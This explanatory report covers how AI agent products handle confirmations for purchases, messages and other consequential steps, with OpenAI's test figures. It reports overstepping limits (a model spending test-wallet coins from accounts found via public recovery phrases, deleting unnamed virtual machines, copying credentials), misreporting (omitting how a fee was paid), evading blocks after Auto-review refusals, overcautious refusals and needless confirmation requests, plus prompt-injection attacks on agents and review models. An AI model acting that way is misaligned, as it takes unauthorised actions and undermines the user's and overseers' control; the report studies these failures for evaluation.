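A user can also ask the agent to restrain her. If she has told it to stop her from ordering sweets on impulse and later asks for a chocolate lava cake, it should check whether she wants to make an exception, and order the cake if she does. If she wants cupcakes for her child's class, it should not ask, because that purchase is unrelated to the habit she wanted to control. OpenAI gives the later instruction priority, which keeps the user in control but weakens the restraint when she is tempted. thezvi would let users bind themselves more firmly, so that overriding an earlier instruction takes real effort.

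### Surprise, harm to others and loss of oversight

Most of these rules, including the budget, the preference for reversible steps and the question about the allergy, protect the user from an outcome she did not expect. Third parties get less attention in the 2025 rules on scope and side effects. OpenAI tells the agent to minimize disruption to "non-users" as well as to the user, but the agent and its user agree on the scope without input from others it affects, such as a colleague who receives an email.

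The revision is more definite about how the model should treat people other than the user. OpenAI defines care as attending to the circumstances of those affected and following relevant social and professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In one example described by Clubic, a user who has privately told the model that she is pregnant asks it to write to her colleagues about changing a restaurant. The model may mention dietary restrictions but not the pregnancy. In another, a user is planning a birthday for his friend Leo, who has recently stopped drinking. The model writes an invitation to ramen and mini-golf without mentioning Leo's sobriety, which protects Leo even though he is not its principal and never spoke to it.

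In one of OpenAI's examples, a user tells the agent to do whatever it takes to get an airline's 150-dollar change fee cancelled. Customer service says it makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. The agent may not invent a death in the family. It has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user is willing to pay. The user might well have approved the lie, but OpenAI restricts how the agent may treat the airline, whatever the user wants.

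Other rules make more sense as protection against losing control of the agent. The shutdown timer, the written record and the duty to pass on stop orders apply even when the agent is making no mistakes and harming nobody. Suppose an agent working on a harmless research task extends its own deadline by a day. The user may lose almost nothing and even be pleased with the result, but she can no longer rely on the agent to stop when it should. In the revised version, OpenAI added explicit guidance on supporting human oversight and correction. In one example reported by Clubic, an agent must stop work and alert the humans when it discovers during a task that some tests of AI models are running without monitoring. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* places the revision amid growing scrutiny after an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI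 models, during testing.

These reasons can conflict. The advertisement that a user wants to send to 500 strangers wouldn't surprise her or reduce her oversight, but it would harm others. An unrequested message that settles a quarrel could benefit everyone involved, yet OpenAI forbids it because the user did not choose it. A developer that cared only about harm would forbid the advertisement and allow the message, while one that cared only about the user's choices would do the reverse.

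### Where a list and judgement give different answers

OpenAI has never relied on lists alone. In 2025 it already told the model to consider the purpose of an instruction as well as its wording, and *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not address. Anthropic relies more on judgement in its constitution for Claude, a written set of principles meant to guide the model's behaviour. thezvi contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action, and thinks the difference has grown since the revision.

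Suppose the best itinerary the agent can find for the London trip costs 4,060 dollars, the user is asleep, and the price will rise to 4,400 dollars by morning. OpenAI's rule forbids the agent from booking it. An agent free to use its judgement might reason that the user wouldn't mind the extra 60 dollars and that booking now saves 340 dollars.

It would be right if the 4,000-dollar limit was only a rough figure. But perhaps the user's employer refuses to reimburse any trip above 4,000 dollars, in which case she could be left with a non-refundable bill for 4,060. Let q be the chance that the limit was only rough. Booking is worthwhile on average when

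q × 340 > (1 − q) × 4,060,

which means that q must be above about 92%. An agent that put q at 95% would book, and one that put it at 90% would wait. Few agents could estimate a stranger's reasons that accurately, particularly when the agent itself had proposed the figure and the user had simply agreed. The strict rule sometimes costs her 340 dollars, but she can predict what it will do, and a simple program can enforce it.

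With invoices, by contrast, OpenAI wants the agent to be more cautious than its written permission requires. Clubic describes an agent that may pay a supplier's recurring invoices below 5,000 dollars without asking. One month the invoice is below the limit, but the supplier's bank details have changed. An agent that checked only the amount and type of payment would pay it. OpenAI wants the agent to stop, because a request to change bank details is a common sign of fraud.

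A developer could add "stop if the bank details change" to the list, and probably should, because this fraud is so common. But no list will cover every trick, and the next fraudster may keep the bank details the same and send an invoice for goods that never arrived. A model that can reason about why the bank details matter has some chance of catching a new trick, though it may also stop legitimate payments that look unusual. thezvi complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases. That criticism also applies to the invoice with changed bank details, since almost any bookkeeper would stop the payment. In a harder example, the supplier would announce the change weeks ahead, from its usual address, with a late fee due that evening.

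Judgement can also fail because the model applies the wrong test. Financiarul's *Un model OpenAI a plătit fără permisiune comisioane dintr-un portofel de test* describes an incident from June 2026, during the training of an internal model in the GPT-5.6 Sol family. The model had to update a prototype for trading cryptocurrency and deploy small programs called smart contracts on Sepolia, a test network for the Ethereum blockchain. Deployment required a fee in Sepolia's own coins, which have no monetary value. Nobody had given the model an account containing coins, and it tried and failed to get some from free services.

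The model then ran a program that generated accounts from recovery phrases that software developers had made public. Anyone who knows a recovery phrase can control the matching account. After checking 362 addresses, the program found an account with enough coins. The model considered whether using them was ethical, concluded that they were practically abandoned and worthless, and paid the fee. Its final report listed the deployment as complete but left out how it had paid. OpenAI found the incident only in September, after extending its monitoring to older records.

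The model may well have been right that the loss was negligible, but it should also have considered that the account holder had not given permission. OpenAI's report, as quoted by Financiarul, also distinguishes a model's estimate of harm from an account holder's consent. The 2025 Model Spec already prohibited acquiring resources without authorisation and called for clear records of what an agent had done. A model that follows a rule against spending from other people's accounts would avoid this mistake without having to estimate harm.

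## What do agent products refuse, and what do they ask about first?

In the London example from OpenAI's Model Spec, the user approves a budget once and the agent books everything within it. OpenAI's products ask more often. *Computer use*, OpenAI's June 2026 guide for developers, recommends that an agent always ask immediately before confirming a financial transaction, even if the user's first message allowed it. OpenAI also tells ChatGPT Work users that its cloud browser will ask before making a payment or confirming a booking. The London traveller would therefore have to approve the flights and the hotel as well as the budget.

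### Six products compared

OpenAI has discontinued two of the six products below, Operator and ChatGPT agent. Operator's rules come from the system card OpenAI published when the product launched. OpenAI later merged Operator into ChatGPT agent, whose rules appear in the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). By September 2026, OpenAI had withdrawn ChatGPT agent and was sending its users to ChatGPT Work.

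Claude in Chrome is a browser extension that also works with Claude Cowork and Claude Code, two of Anthropic's other agents. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists what the extension may do. Google's equivalent is auto browse, a feature of Gemini in Chrome that 9to5Google (2026) described at its release. The last product, Work, from the French company Mistral, acts in connected programs such as Gmail. Mistral's *Safety and approvals* sets out the rules it follows.

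In the table, "supervised" means the agent stops if the user stops watching. "Not named" means the developer's rules don't mention the act, although a broader rule may cover it.

| Product and date of rules | Purchases | Bank transfers and trading | Accepting terms | Creating accounts | Sending email | Public posting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, January 2025 | Asks | Refuses | Not named | Not named | Asks, supervised | Not named |
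| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Asks, but refuses regulated goods | Refuses account transfers | Not named | Not named | Asks, supervised | Not named |
| ChatGPT Work's cloud browser, November 2026 | Asks | Asks (general rule) | Asks (general rule) | Asks (general rule) | Depends on settings for connected apps | Not named |
| Claude in Chrome, November 2026 | Refuses | Refuses | Not named | Refuses | Depends on mode | Depends on mode |
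| Gemini in Chrome, January 2026 | User presses the button | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named | User presses the button |
| Mistral's Work, undated | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named | Asks | Asks |

As a general rule, ChatGPT Work must get the user's confirmation before any action that she might struggle to undo or that would commit her, for example financially or legally. OpenAI does not promise that the agent will carry out everything she approves, so the agent may still decline a bank transfer that she has confirmed.

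Agent products differ most in how they handle purchases. Claude in Chrome will not buy a five-dollar phone case, ChatGPT Work will buy one after asking, and xAI's Grok Bot can pay with a saved card without separate approval. Gemini in Chrome leaves the last click to the user, according to 9to5Google, while The Decoder says it asks the user to confirm. These protections are not quite the same, because a user who presses the shop's button sees the shop's total, whereas a confirmation written by an agent shows the agent's description of the purchase.

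These rules rarely mention accepting terms. An agent nearly always has to accept terms to open an account or book a room, so developers may treat this as part of the larger action. That leaves a gap when the terms matter more than the price, as with a free trial that renews as a paid subscription.

Anyone comparing products has to read the developers' own documents closely. The AI Agent Index has a field for the approvals each agent requires, but its entry for ChatGPT agent gives only one example, checking out a shopping cart. The system card for the same agent also covers emails and changes to who can open a document. A developer's own pages can also be inconsistent. Anthropic's permissions guide allows Claude to enter potentially sensitive information into a website with the user's explicit permission, but its *Use Claude in Chrome safely* lists entering sensitive data as prohibited.

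### When the model asks

In the simplest kind of confirmation, the model itself asks the user. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user told Operator to email someone for a password reset. The model wrote the email, then asked whether to send it. The model asks this question instead of making its next tool call, so nothing happens until the user answers. The model then clicks "Send" or changes the draft.

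OpenAI advises developers to have the agent ask the user as late as possible. An agent booking a hotel should compare the rooms and fill in the form first, then ask just before it presses "Book", when the user can see the exact room and price. The exception is sensitive data, such as a passport number. OpenAI counts typing it into a form as sending it, because a web page can transmit text before anyone presses a button, so the agent should ask before typing.

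When an agent asks for approval, it should explain the action, the risk and how it will use any data. It may ask about several risky steps at once if they are imminent and clearly defined. For example, it could ask whether to pay 310 dollars for a room and email a colleague the address. It should not add "and deal with any changes later", because the user cannot know what she would be approving.

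Some products also show a plan before they start. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* tells users to check that Gemini has understood the request before they click "Start Task", and to confirm sensitive steps later. The older version of Claude's side panel lists the websites Claude will visit and the approach it will take. Once the user approves this plan, Claude can work within it but still has to ask before steps such as downloading a file. A plan can let the user catch a mistake, such as a hotel search in the wrong city, before the agent starts work rather than at checkout, but it can't include prices the agent hasn't found yet.

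If a product relies on the model to decide when to ask for confirmation, the model may fail to recognise that a step needs it. A hostile web page that gets the model to forward a private email may also get it to classify the forwarding as routine and send the email without asking the user.

### When other software stops the action

Developers can add a check outside the model. Google does this for programmers who build their own agents, as Google's *Computer use* explains:

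1. The programmer's application sends the model the user's request and a screenshot.
2. The model proposes an action, such as a click or a keystroke. Recent Gemini models also give a reason for it.
3. An internal safety system may classify the proposal as allowed, blocked or in need of confirmation.
4. The application then carries out the action, leaves it out or asks the user.

Google's system can classify a click on "Buy" as needing confirmation, but the application does the clicking, so its programmer has to make sure it follows the classification. A badly written application could ignore it.

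In Claude's "Automatically approve" mode, the product checks each action before running it and blocks any it judges unsafe. Claude then looks for a safer way to finish the task or asks the user. After repeated blocks, Claude goes back to asking about every step. This mode is the default in the newer side panel, but Anthropic recommends that users supervise it closely or switch to manual approval for work that involves money or messages. "Skip all approvals" removes both the questions and the automatic check, but the ban on purchases still applies, as it does in every mode.

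OpenAI has a similar feature called Auto-review. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) says that the company's most advanced models review important actions, which is intended to prevent unauthorised sharing of sensitive information. The ChatGPT desktop app also checks its use of site tools, which are functions that a website offers directly to agents. According to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*, ChatGPT reviews the tool and the information it would receive before each call.

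A second model may catch an attack that fooled the first, but it can also be attacked. Anthropic's automatic check can see the latest screenshot, so a hostile page could contain text aimed at both the check and Claude.

For connected apps, ChatGPT may show a card with buttons instead of asking in ordinary conversation. OpenAI explains that "Allow once" approves only the current action, while "Allow low-risk actions" also approves future low-risk actions in the same account. A user in a hurry could easily grant more than she intended. For some individual apps, she can also choose "Allow all actions", which the standard account-wide menu does not offer. Even with that setting, ChatGPT may deny a sensitive action without showing her a card.

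### Watching and taking over

Operator had a "watch mode" for websites where a mistake could do more damage, such as email services. If the user became inactive or moved to another page, the agent paused until she came back. This could show that someone was present, but not that she was reading the screen. Once ChatGPT agent entered a sensitive site through its visual browser, it kept watch mode on for the rest of the task.

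It also took away much of the convenience. ChatGPT Work's cloud browser can work unattended even on signed-in sites, pausing when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation. A user can't supervise an agent that works while she sleeps, so she has to rely more on the confirmation. Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* advises against scheduling important or sensitive tasks because a user who is offline may be unable to stop a mistake.

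In a takeover, the user does a step herself and then gives control back. When ChatGPT agent reached a login page, it paused and asked the user to take over the remote browser. OpenAI captured no screenshots while she typed, which kept passwords and other sensitive details away from the model. The agent then tried to continue where it had stopped. Similarly, an agent could fill a basket, let the user enter her card number, and then file the receipt.

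Before the cloud browser shows its special sign-in form, a separate model checks the request for signs of phishing, the theft of passwords through fake pages. The user can inspect the address and the live website before she types her password, which goes directly to the remote browser without the model seeing it. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* reports mixed results. Some sites blocked the login, and the agent sometimes asked the reviewer to take over when the interface had frozen.

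Hiding the password from the agent helps protect the password, but once signed in, the agent still has an open session on the site until the session expires or the user clears it. In an email account, the agent can use that session to send messages, so OpenAI still needs confirmations after login.

### Rules that developers can change

Until early 2026, OpenAI trained its computer-using models to follow a single policy on when to ask the user. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a model trained to follow both a platform policy for high-risk actions and a confirmation policy that a developer can write into its instructions. OpenAI can now correct its own policy quickly by changing the text instead of retraining the model. OpenAI also says users could in future make the policy stricter for themselves, but it did not offer this at launch.

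The developer guide from June 2026 suggests sorting actions into three groups:

| What the agent should do | Examples |
|---|---|
| Hand the step to the user | The final step of changing a password; getting past a browser's security warning |
| Always ask immediately beforehand | Paying; sending or posting a message; deleting data; subscribing to notifications; medical-care actions |
| Proceed if the user's first message explicitly allowed it | Logging in; uploading a file; passing an age check; accepting an "are you sure?" warning |

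The last group could cause trouble on a booking site. Suppose a user tells the agent in advance to accept any warnings, and the site shows "This rate is non-refundable. Are you sure?" Under these rules, the agent may accept the warning without asking her, although it must still ask before paying. If it then mentions only the room and the price, she could approve the payment without knowing that it is non-refundable.

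A developer can prevent this by adding its own rule. A travel company could require its agent to state the cancellation terms in every request for payment, or to ask before opening any account. Businesses that build agents inside ChatGPT have a similar choice. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* says that actions that change data need human approval by default, and that an agent's author can configure this. So in an office, the colleague who built the agent may decide how often it asks, and the person whose name is on the email may never have seen the setting.

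### Why refuse when the user wants it?

Operator refused stock trades and banking transactions. ChatGPT agent refused to move money between accounts, gamble or buy regulated goods. It was also supposed to refuse decisions about housing, employment or credit based on highly sensitive personal data.

The earlier calculation about interruptions gives one reason. Even after a question, an expected loss of p × (1 − d) × L remains, plus the question's own cost, c. If v is the value to the user of having the agent do the job for her, the agent should leave the job to her when

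p × (1 − d) × L + c > v.

Suppose that an agent gets a 20,000-dollar transfer wrong once in a hundred times, and that the user, when asked first, catches four errors in five. The expected loss is still 0.01 × 0.2 × 20,000 = 40 dollars per transfer, and asking her adds 50 cents, for a total of 40.50 dollars. Letting the agent fill in the bank's form might save her only 5 dollars' worth of time, so she is better off making the transfer herself.

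This assumes that she makes no mistakes. If she sends the money to the wrong account once in 500 transfers, her own expected loss is also 40 dollars, and there is no longer a reason to refuse. The case for refusal therefore depends on how reliable agents are at the time. OpenAI presented Operator's refusals as a choice for "this early stage", which fits that reasoning.

The risk of attack gives developers another reason to refuse transfers outright. If a product transfers money on request, an attacker who takes control of the agent can try to transfer it too. Asking the user to confirm may stop the theft, but refusing all transfers gives the attacker one more obstacle.

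Other refusals protect people outside the conversation. A user cannot waive the rules on selling regulated chemicals, and a tenant has not agreed to let a landlord's agent reject him because of his medical history. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep automated programs out, are a more debatable case. OpenAI's guide would let an agent solve one if the user approves, but Anthropic forbids Claude to bypass them. The user can consent for herself, but not for the website that put the puzzle there.

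Blame may matter to developers as well. Anthropic's permissions guide says Claude is not allowed to make purchases, but the company also tells users that they remain responsible for everything Claude does for them in the browser, including purchases. Anthropic probably expects Claude to make some purchases despite the rule.

### The complaint of paternalism

Browsers let adults spend their own money badly, which is a strong argument against banning agents from making any purchases. If an agent buying a $5 phone case is wrong 5% of the time, and the user catches four in five errors when asked to confirm, the expected loss from the remaining errors is 5 cents. If asking costs the user another 50 cents, anyone who saves more than 55 cents' worth of time gains from letting the agent buy the case.

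The choice of what to ban can also look arbitrary. A user of Claude in Chrome can turn off every approval for emails, even though an email could reveal a colleague's salary to the whole company, but no setting lets Claude buy a phone case.

A broad rule can block harmless work. In *Agent mode menu disappeared after recent performance issues (Plus plan)*, a complaint on OpenAI's community forum, a user describes giving the old ChatGPT agent the name and password of a test account so that it could try out a test website. ChatGPT Work refused, even after the user had logged in by hand. The account existed only for testing, so it presumably held little that needed protection. This is one user's report of one task, but the rule against passwords in the conversation would produce the same result for anyone testing a website.

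It is reasonable for developers to make agents refuse large transfers when the user can make the transfer herself in a few minutes and an agent's error could lose her savings. The case for refusal is weaker if she uses an agent because a disability makes ordinary websites hard to operate. The agent's help is then worth much more to her than a few minutes saved, and she may not be able to make the transfer herself. A spending limit would suit her better than a ban, although a limit alone would not stop an attacker from spending up to it.

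When Operator launched, Futurism argued that requiring users to approve important steps undercut the idea of an agent acting for them. A product that refuses to make purchases avoids this criticism, but it leaves the purchase undone.

### What became looser and what became stricter

OpenAI first tightened its rules in 2026 and then relaxed them. ChatGPT agent had been able to use signed-in websites, with the user watching on sensitive ones. When the cloud browser arrived in July 2026, OpenAI limited it to public pages. It could not sign in or pay, and a task that needed either stopped. Notebookcheck reported that OpenAI reversed its position on sign-ins shortly after its documentation had said the opposite. By November the browser could also make payments after asking, and ChatGPT Wallet had given OpenAI's dots a separate way to pay.

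In August 2026, OpenAI's desktop app became able to read a user's text messages on a Mac and to draft or send new ones, according to the company's *ChatGPT Business* (2026).

Anthropic has loosened some limits and tightened others. Its 2025 pilot of Claude for Chrome asked before making purchases and blocked financial websites, according to eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot*. By late 2026, Claude could visit financial websites with permission but could no longer buy anything. Anthropic's August 2026 permissions guide prohibited Claude from emptying the trash or permanently deleting emails in any mode, but by November Claude could do both with the user's explicit permission. A deleted email may be impossible to recover, while a shop will often refund a purchase, so reversibility alone can't explain why Anthropic relaxed the rule on deletion but kept the one on purchases.

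In June 2026, Google documented a setting that lets developers switch off particular safety policies in its computer-use tool, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Computer use* (2026), an independent log of changes to Google's documentation. Google warned that the setting might not remove every request for confirmation, so a developer who turns a policy off must still write the code that stops and asks the user.

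## How are models trained to ask first, and how often do they?

If a product relies on the model to ask for approval, its developer has to train the model to recognise a risky step and stop just before taking it. The model may fail to recognise, for example, that a button labelled "Continue" places an order. Between January 2025 and September 2026, OpenAI published test results on how often its models ask and, more recently, on how often they spend money or send messages without permission. The figures can't be applied to Claude or Gemini, whose developers have their own rules and training.

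### From a written policy to a habit

After OpenAI had its policy on risky actions for Operator, it trained the model with supervised learning and reinforcement learning. In supervised learning, a model learns to imitate examples, and some of Operator's examples came from human trainers who demonstrated tasks on a computer. A demonstration of a purchase could end at the checkout with a question to the user instead of a click on the buy button. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI credits this stage with teaching Operator to reason and to correct its own errors, but it has not explained how either stage taught the model to ask.

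How often a model learns to ask depends heavily on how its training is scored. In an invented example, a grader deducts 9 points when the model skips a required confirmation and 1 point when it asks needlessly. If r is the chance that a step requires confirmation, the model loses an average of 9 × r points by acting without asking and 1 − r points by asking, so it scores best by asking whenever r is above 10%. If there is no deduction for needless questions, it scores best by asking about everything. If the grader rewards only finished tasks, the score gives no incentive to ask.

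The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a little more detail about a later OpenAI model, Astra, the model behind the always-on agents called dots. OpenAI trained Astra to be careful with consequential actions and to follow a confirmation policy in its instructions. It also had the model work through many examples of how the Model Spec applies to real situations, and penalised cheating and unauthorised actions during training tasks. OpenAI has not disclosed the size of the penalties, the number of examples or whether the model was rewarded for asking.

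Since GPT-5.4, OpenAI's models have had to follow whatever policy is in their instructions, which is harder to teach than one fixed policy. A travel company, for example, may write a rule that did not appear in training, and the model has to apply it correctly the first time.

A model also has to remember the rule. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs. It had paused internal use of a new long-running model after several incidents, and it turned the failures into tests. The company says that improving the model's performance on those tests made its behaviour safer in real use.

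### The first baseline

Operator's system card gave the first published figures. Before OpenAI added safeguards, Operator made 13 errors on 100 prompts, and five of them were more serious than the rest. With so few prompts, the true rate of these more serious errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%.

After adding the safeguards, OpenAI measured how often Operator asked for confirmation when it was required, a rate called confirmation recall. The average was 92% on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action, so Operator missed about one required confirmation in twelve. OpenAI did not publish a score for each category, and the average could include one in which Operator asked only half the time.

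OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from model mistakes by about 90%, which seems optimistic. A confirmation prevents harm only if the agent asks and the user then spots the error, so the reduction should be roughly recall multiplied by the share of errors that users catch. With a recall of 92%, users would have to catch about 98% of the errors they were shown to reach a 90% reduction. If they caught 80%, the reduction would be 74%, and the five serious errors per hundred tasks would fall to 1.3 instead of 0.5. OpenAI may have weighted the errors by severity or used another method, but it did not show the calculation.

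OpenAI also generated an artificial set of the tasks that Operator was supposed to refuse outright, and it refused 94% of them.

### ChatGPT agent asked about as often but refused less

In July 2025, OpenAI compared ChatGPT agent with two versions of Operator, one built on GPT-4o and the other on o3, a model trained to reason at length before it answers.

| Test | Operator (GPT-4o) | Operator (o3) | ChatGPT agent |
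|---|---|---|---|
| Asks when a confirmation is needed | 90.8% | 92.1% | 91.0% |
| Refuses high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers | 92% | 98% | 89% |
| Resists planted text telling it to fetch private data and leak it | 58% | 75% | 67% |

OpenAI called the 91.0% an underestimate because the test had wrongly counted many correct responses as failures. Among the actions OpenAI considered critical, the new agent asked before 100% of financial transactions, 99.9% of high-stakes communications and 100% of changes to permissions, such as those controlling who can open a shared document. Most of its real failures to ask were therefore probably on less serious actions.

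The drop in refusals is harder to dismiss. The o3 version of Operator refused 98% of high-stakes financial requests and its successor refused 89%, so the share it failed to refuse rose from 2% to 11%. The agent might still have asked for confirmation before completing those transfers, but a user who had just requested a transfer would presumably say yes, so the confirmation would add little protection.

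OpenAI relied on eight manual tests to check whether the agent would share sensitive data by mistake. The agent passed all eight, but an agent that leaked data in a quarter of such tests would still pass all eight about one time in ten.

### What recall leaves out

An agent that asked before every click would have a recall of 100%, but it would interrupt users too often to be useful. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps, of which 20 need confirmation. One model asks about 18 of the 20 and asks 2 needless questions. Another asks about all 20 but also asks 300 needless questions. The second model has higher recall, although only one in sixteen of its questions was necessary. To show this difference, developers would have to report needless questions as well as recall.

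Training for caution can make a model too cautious. OpenAI tuned Operator's refusals to be especially cautious, and Operator scored 55% on a standard test of whether a model avoids refusing acceptable requests, compared with 90% for GPT-4o. That test covered refusals, but a model can learn to ask the user too often in the same way.

In March 2026 OpenAI listed "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" among the deceptive behaviours it monitors, having found it in GPT-5.1 Thinking. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) helps explain why such questions count as deceptive. It describes a test named Confirmation Consent, which looks for an agent that asks permission to avoid work when the task is clear and no policy requires a pause. OpenAI used the test to find out whether a second model could detect this habit by reading the agent's reasoning, so it does not measure how often ordinary users get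 such questions.

Recall also counts a bad question as much as a good one. An agent that has chosen the wrong night might ask "Shall I complete the booking?" without giving the date. If the user approves, the agent books the wrong night, and its recall score doesn't drop. How often users catch such errors depends on the users as well as the model, so testing the model alone can't measure it.

Recall also excludes errors in actions that the policy lets the model take without asking. If Operator's policy did not require the model to ask before adding a reminder, the model could put the wrong date on the user's medication reminder every day without lowering its recall.

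### The scores in 2026

OpenAI introduced what it called an improved confirmation test in March 2026, so the later scores are not directly comparable with those from 2025. The GPT-5.6 card gives results for seven models:

| Model | Financial transactions | High-stakes communications | General confirmations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 99% | 99% | 91% |
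| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 99% | 93% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 98% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 99% | 93% |

The models did not get noticeably better at asking first over this period, even though they became far more capable. Sol, the most capable of the GPT-5.6 models, scored slightly lower than GPT-5.2 in every column. OpenAI did not report how many cases each score is based on, so a difference of one or two points may be due to chance.

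An agent with a general score of 93% may still skip a confirmation in a typical week, because it may need approval many times. If it needs ten confirmations and has an independent 7% chance of skipping each one, the probability that it skips at least one is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%. In practice misses probably cluster, because a model that fails to ask on one awkward website will tend to fail there again. A user who visits that site every day may therefore see far more misses than one who avoids it.

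### Payments and messages without permission

For Astra, OpenAI also tested what happens when an agent does not ask. It put its models into realistic copies of workplace software, including email, messaging and sales programs, and counted the tasks that ended in an outcome the user had not authorised. OpenAI made the tasks deliberately difficult, with ambiguous instructions, easily confused items and complicated permissions, but every task could be finished safely. The models did each set of tasks with and without a written confirmation policy in their instructions.

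| Outcome | Policy in the instructions? | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised transaction | No | 33.5% | 24.6% | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Unauthorised transaction | Yes | 5.3% | 4.6% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised external message | No | 15.6% | 10.6% | 12.9% | 1.7% |
| Unauthorised external message | Yes | 7.3% | 6.6% | 8.4% | 1.4% |

Sol made unauthorised transactions at a rate of 38% without the policy and 7.4% with it. Much of the older models' restraint with money therefore came from reading the policy at the start of the task. Without the policy, Astra was much more careful than the others, which suggests that its training had taught it some caution.

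OpenAI gives ordinary users the policy by default, so the second and fourth rows are closer to what they would get. In those rows, Astra's lead over the cheaper Terra nearly disappears on transactions (4.3% against 4.6%) but remains large on messages.

Sol's 7.4% differs from what its 98% on asking before financial transactions would suggest, most likely because these tasks were harder. A model that normally asks before paying may wrongly treat a payment as already approved. For example, if the user has approved a payment to one supplier, the agent may pay another with a similar name. The confirmation scores measure whether a model asks in fairly clear cases, while the workplace tests measure what it does when it is unclear whether the user has agreed. OpenAI selected difficult cases, so the rates are not estimates for everyday use.

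OpenAI has also found models overstepping in its own programming work. To predict how a new model will behave, it has the model continue from the beginnings of real coding sessions by its staff, while another model simulates the tool responses. A monitor then grades any misconduct from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to.

In this kind of test, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a level 3 rate of 0.01%. It also reports that GPT-5.5 sometimes acted when the user was only asking questions, which is a milder fault. An agent with this fault might change a user's flight when asked only how much the change would cost.

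GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw a similar increase in real use by its staff. In one case, a user authorised Sol to delete three named remote virtual machines, which are computers simulated in a data centre. When Sol could not find machines with those names, it picked three others without asking and stopped the programs running on them. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one machine might be lost. In another case, a user asked Sol only to keep a job running. When the job could not read its files, Sol searched for saved login credentials and copied them to a different computer.

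OpenAI attributes the increase partly to persistence. A model that tries harder to finish a task is more useful, but it is also more likely to treat a missing permission as another obstacle. Such cases remained rare. In a later comparison covering 50,319 simulated tasks, the monitor flagged Sol at level 3 or above 66 times, or about once in 760 tasks. It flagged Astra about half as many times.

### When the answer is no

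Asking protects the user only if the agent accepts a refusal. OpenAI tested this with Auto-review, which uses a second model to check the agent's actions. Each test began just after Auto-review had blocked an action. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, and Astra in none. Sol mostly did this by retrying nearly the same command, despite an instruction in the refusal not to.

A second test used warnings from the environment, such as a message denying access to a file. In 64% of runs, Sol looked for another way to do what the warning forbade, while Astra did so in 19%. Most of the situations were low-stakes. OpenAI built both tests after it finished training Astra, so Astra could not have been trained on them. Neither test included a user saying no, which a model may treat differently from an error message.

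Dots work for days, so permission can change during a task. OpenAI gave them their own, stricter confirmation policy and tested them on 49 tasks, changing the circumstances halfway through each, for instance by withdrawing a permission. The dots responded correctly in 45 tasks, including all 17 in which the permission explicitly changed. The other four involved some ambiguity about what the dot could still do.

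The dots had more trouble with a series of tasks. OpenAI gave each dot a first task, then five or ten related ones, then a last task. The dot's permissions often changed between tasks without the user mentioning it. The dots exceeded their limits in 8.6% of samples with five tasks in between and 19.7% with ten. OpenAI rated these violations as moderate, such as carrying information from one task to another or editing a shared document, and found no severe ones. The longest series had twelve tasks, far fewer than an assistant would complete in a year of handling a user's messages.

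Internal and outside testers also tried to trick dots into disclosing information or exceeding their instructions. They found weaknesses in how the dots sought confirmation, including when a user had told a dot never to ask permission and to work entirely alone. OpenAI revised the confirmation policy, and this resolved the problem in the scenarios it retested.

A model that suspects a test may ask more carefully than it would in a real shop. In the simulated coding sessions, Astra's written reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 8.83% of cases. The figure was 0.75% in the original sessions, which came from several models doing real work. OpenAI acknowledges this limitation and warns that an absence of failures in its tests does not prove a model reliable elsewhere.

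### Public and outside tests

OpenAI has also released a set of tests for its whole rulebook, the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short conversations that check 225 points in the rulebook. A grading model scores each answer from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counts as following the rules. GPT-4o followed them in 72% of conversations, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%.

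These percentages are little evidence of how agents handle purchases or emails, because the conversations were text only and did not yet include agentic settings. Guo and Wolfe explain that, for the time being, OpenAI measured agents' behaviour with other, internal tests. The conversations were also simple and everyday, without tricks. A model could correctly answer in such a conversation that it should stay within a budget and still overspend on a real booking site.

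OpenAI did use an outside tester for attacks on agents. Gray Swan, which tests AI systems against attackers, tried 1,810 selected prompt injections on Astra, some aimed at unauthorised payments and others at stealing or destroying data. Given 15 attempts in each scenario, the attackers succeeded at least once in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own test of planted instructions, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks. The two results differ partly because Gray Swan's attackers needed only one success in 15 attempts. Someone who plants text on a website can usually try as often as they like.

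By November, *Deployment safety*, OpenAI's index of system cards, listed October updates for the smaller GPT-6 models and a new model named GPT-6.1 Terra. OpenAI can also rewrite the confirmation policy between releases, so a score from September may not describe the agent a user has today.

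## Do users catch mistakes when asked to approve?

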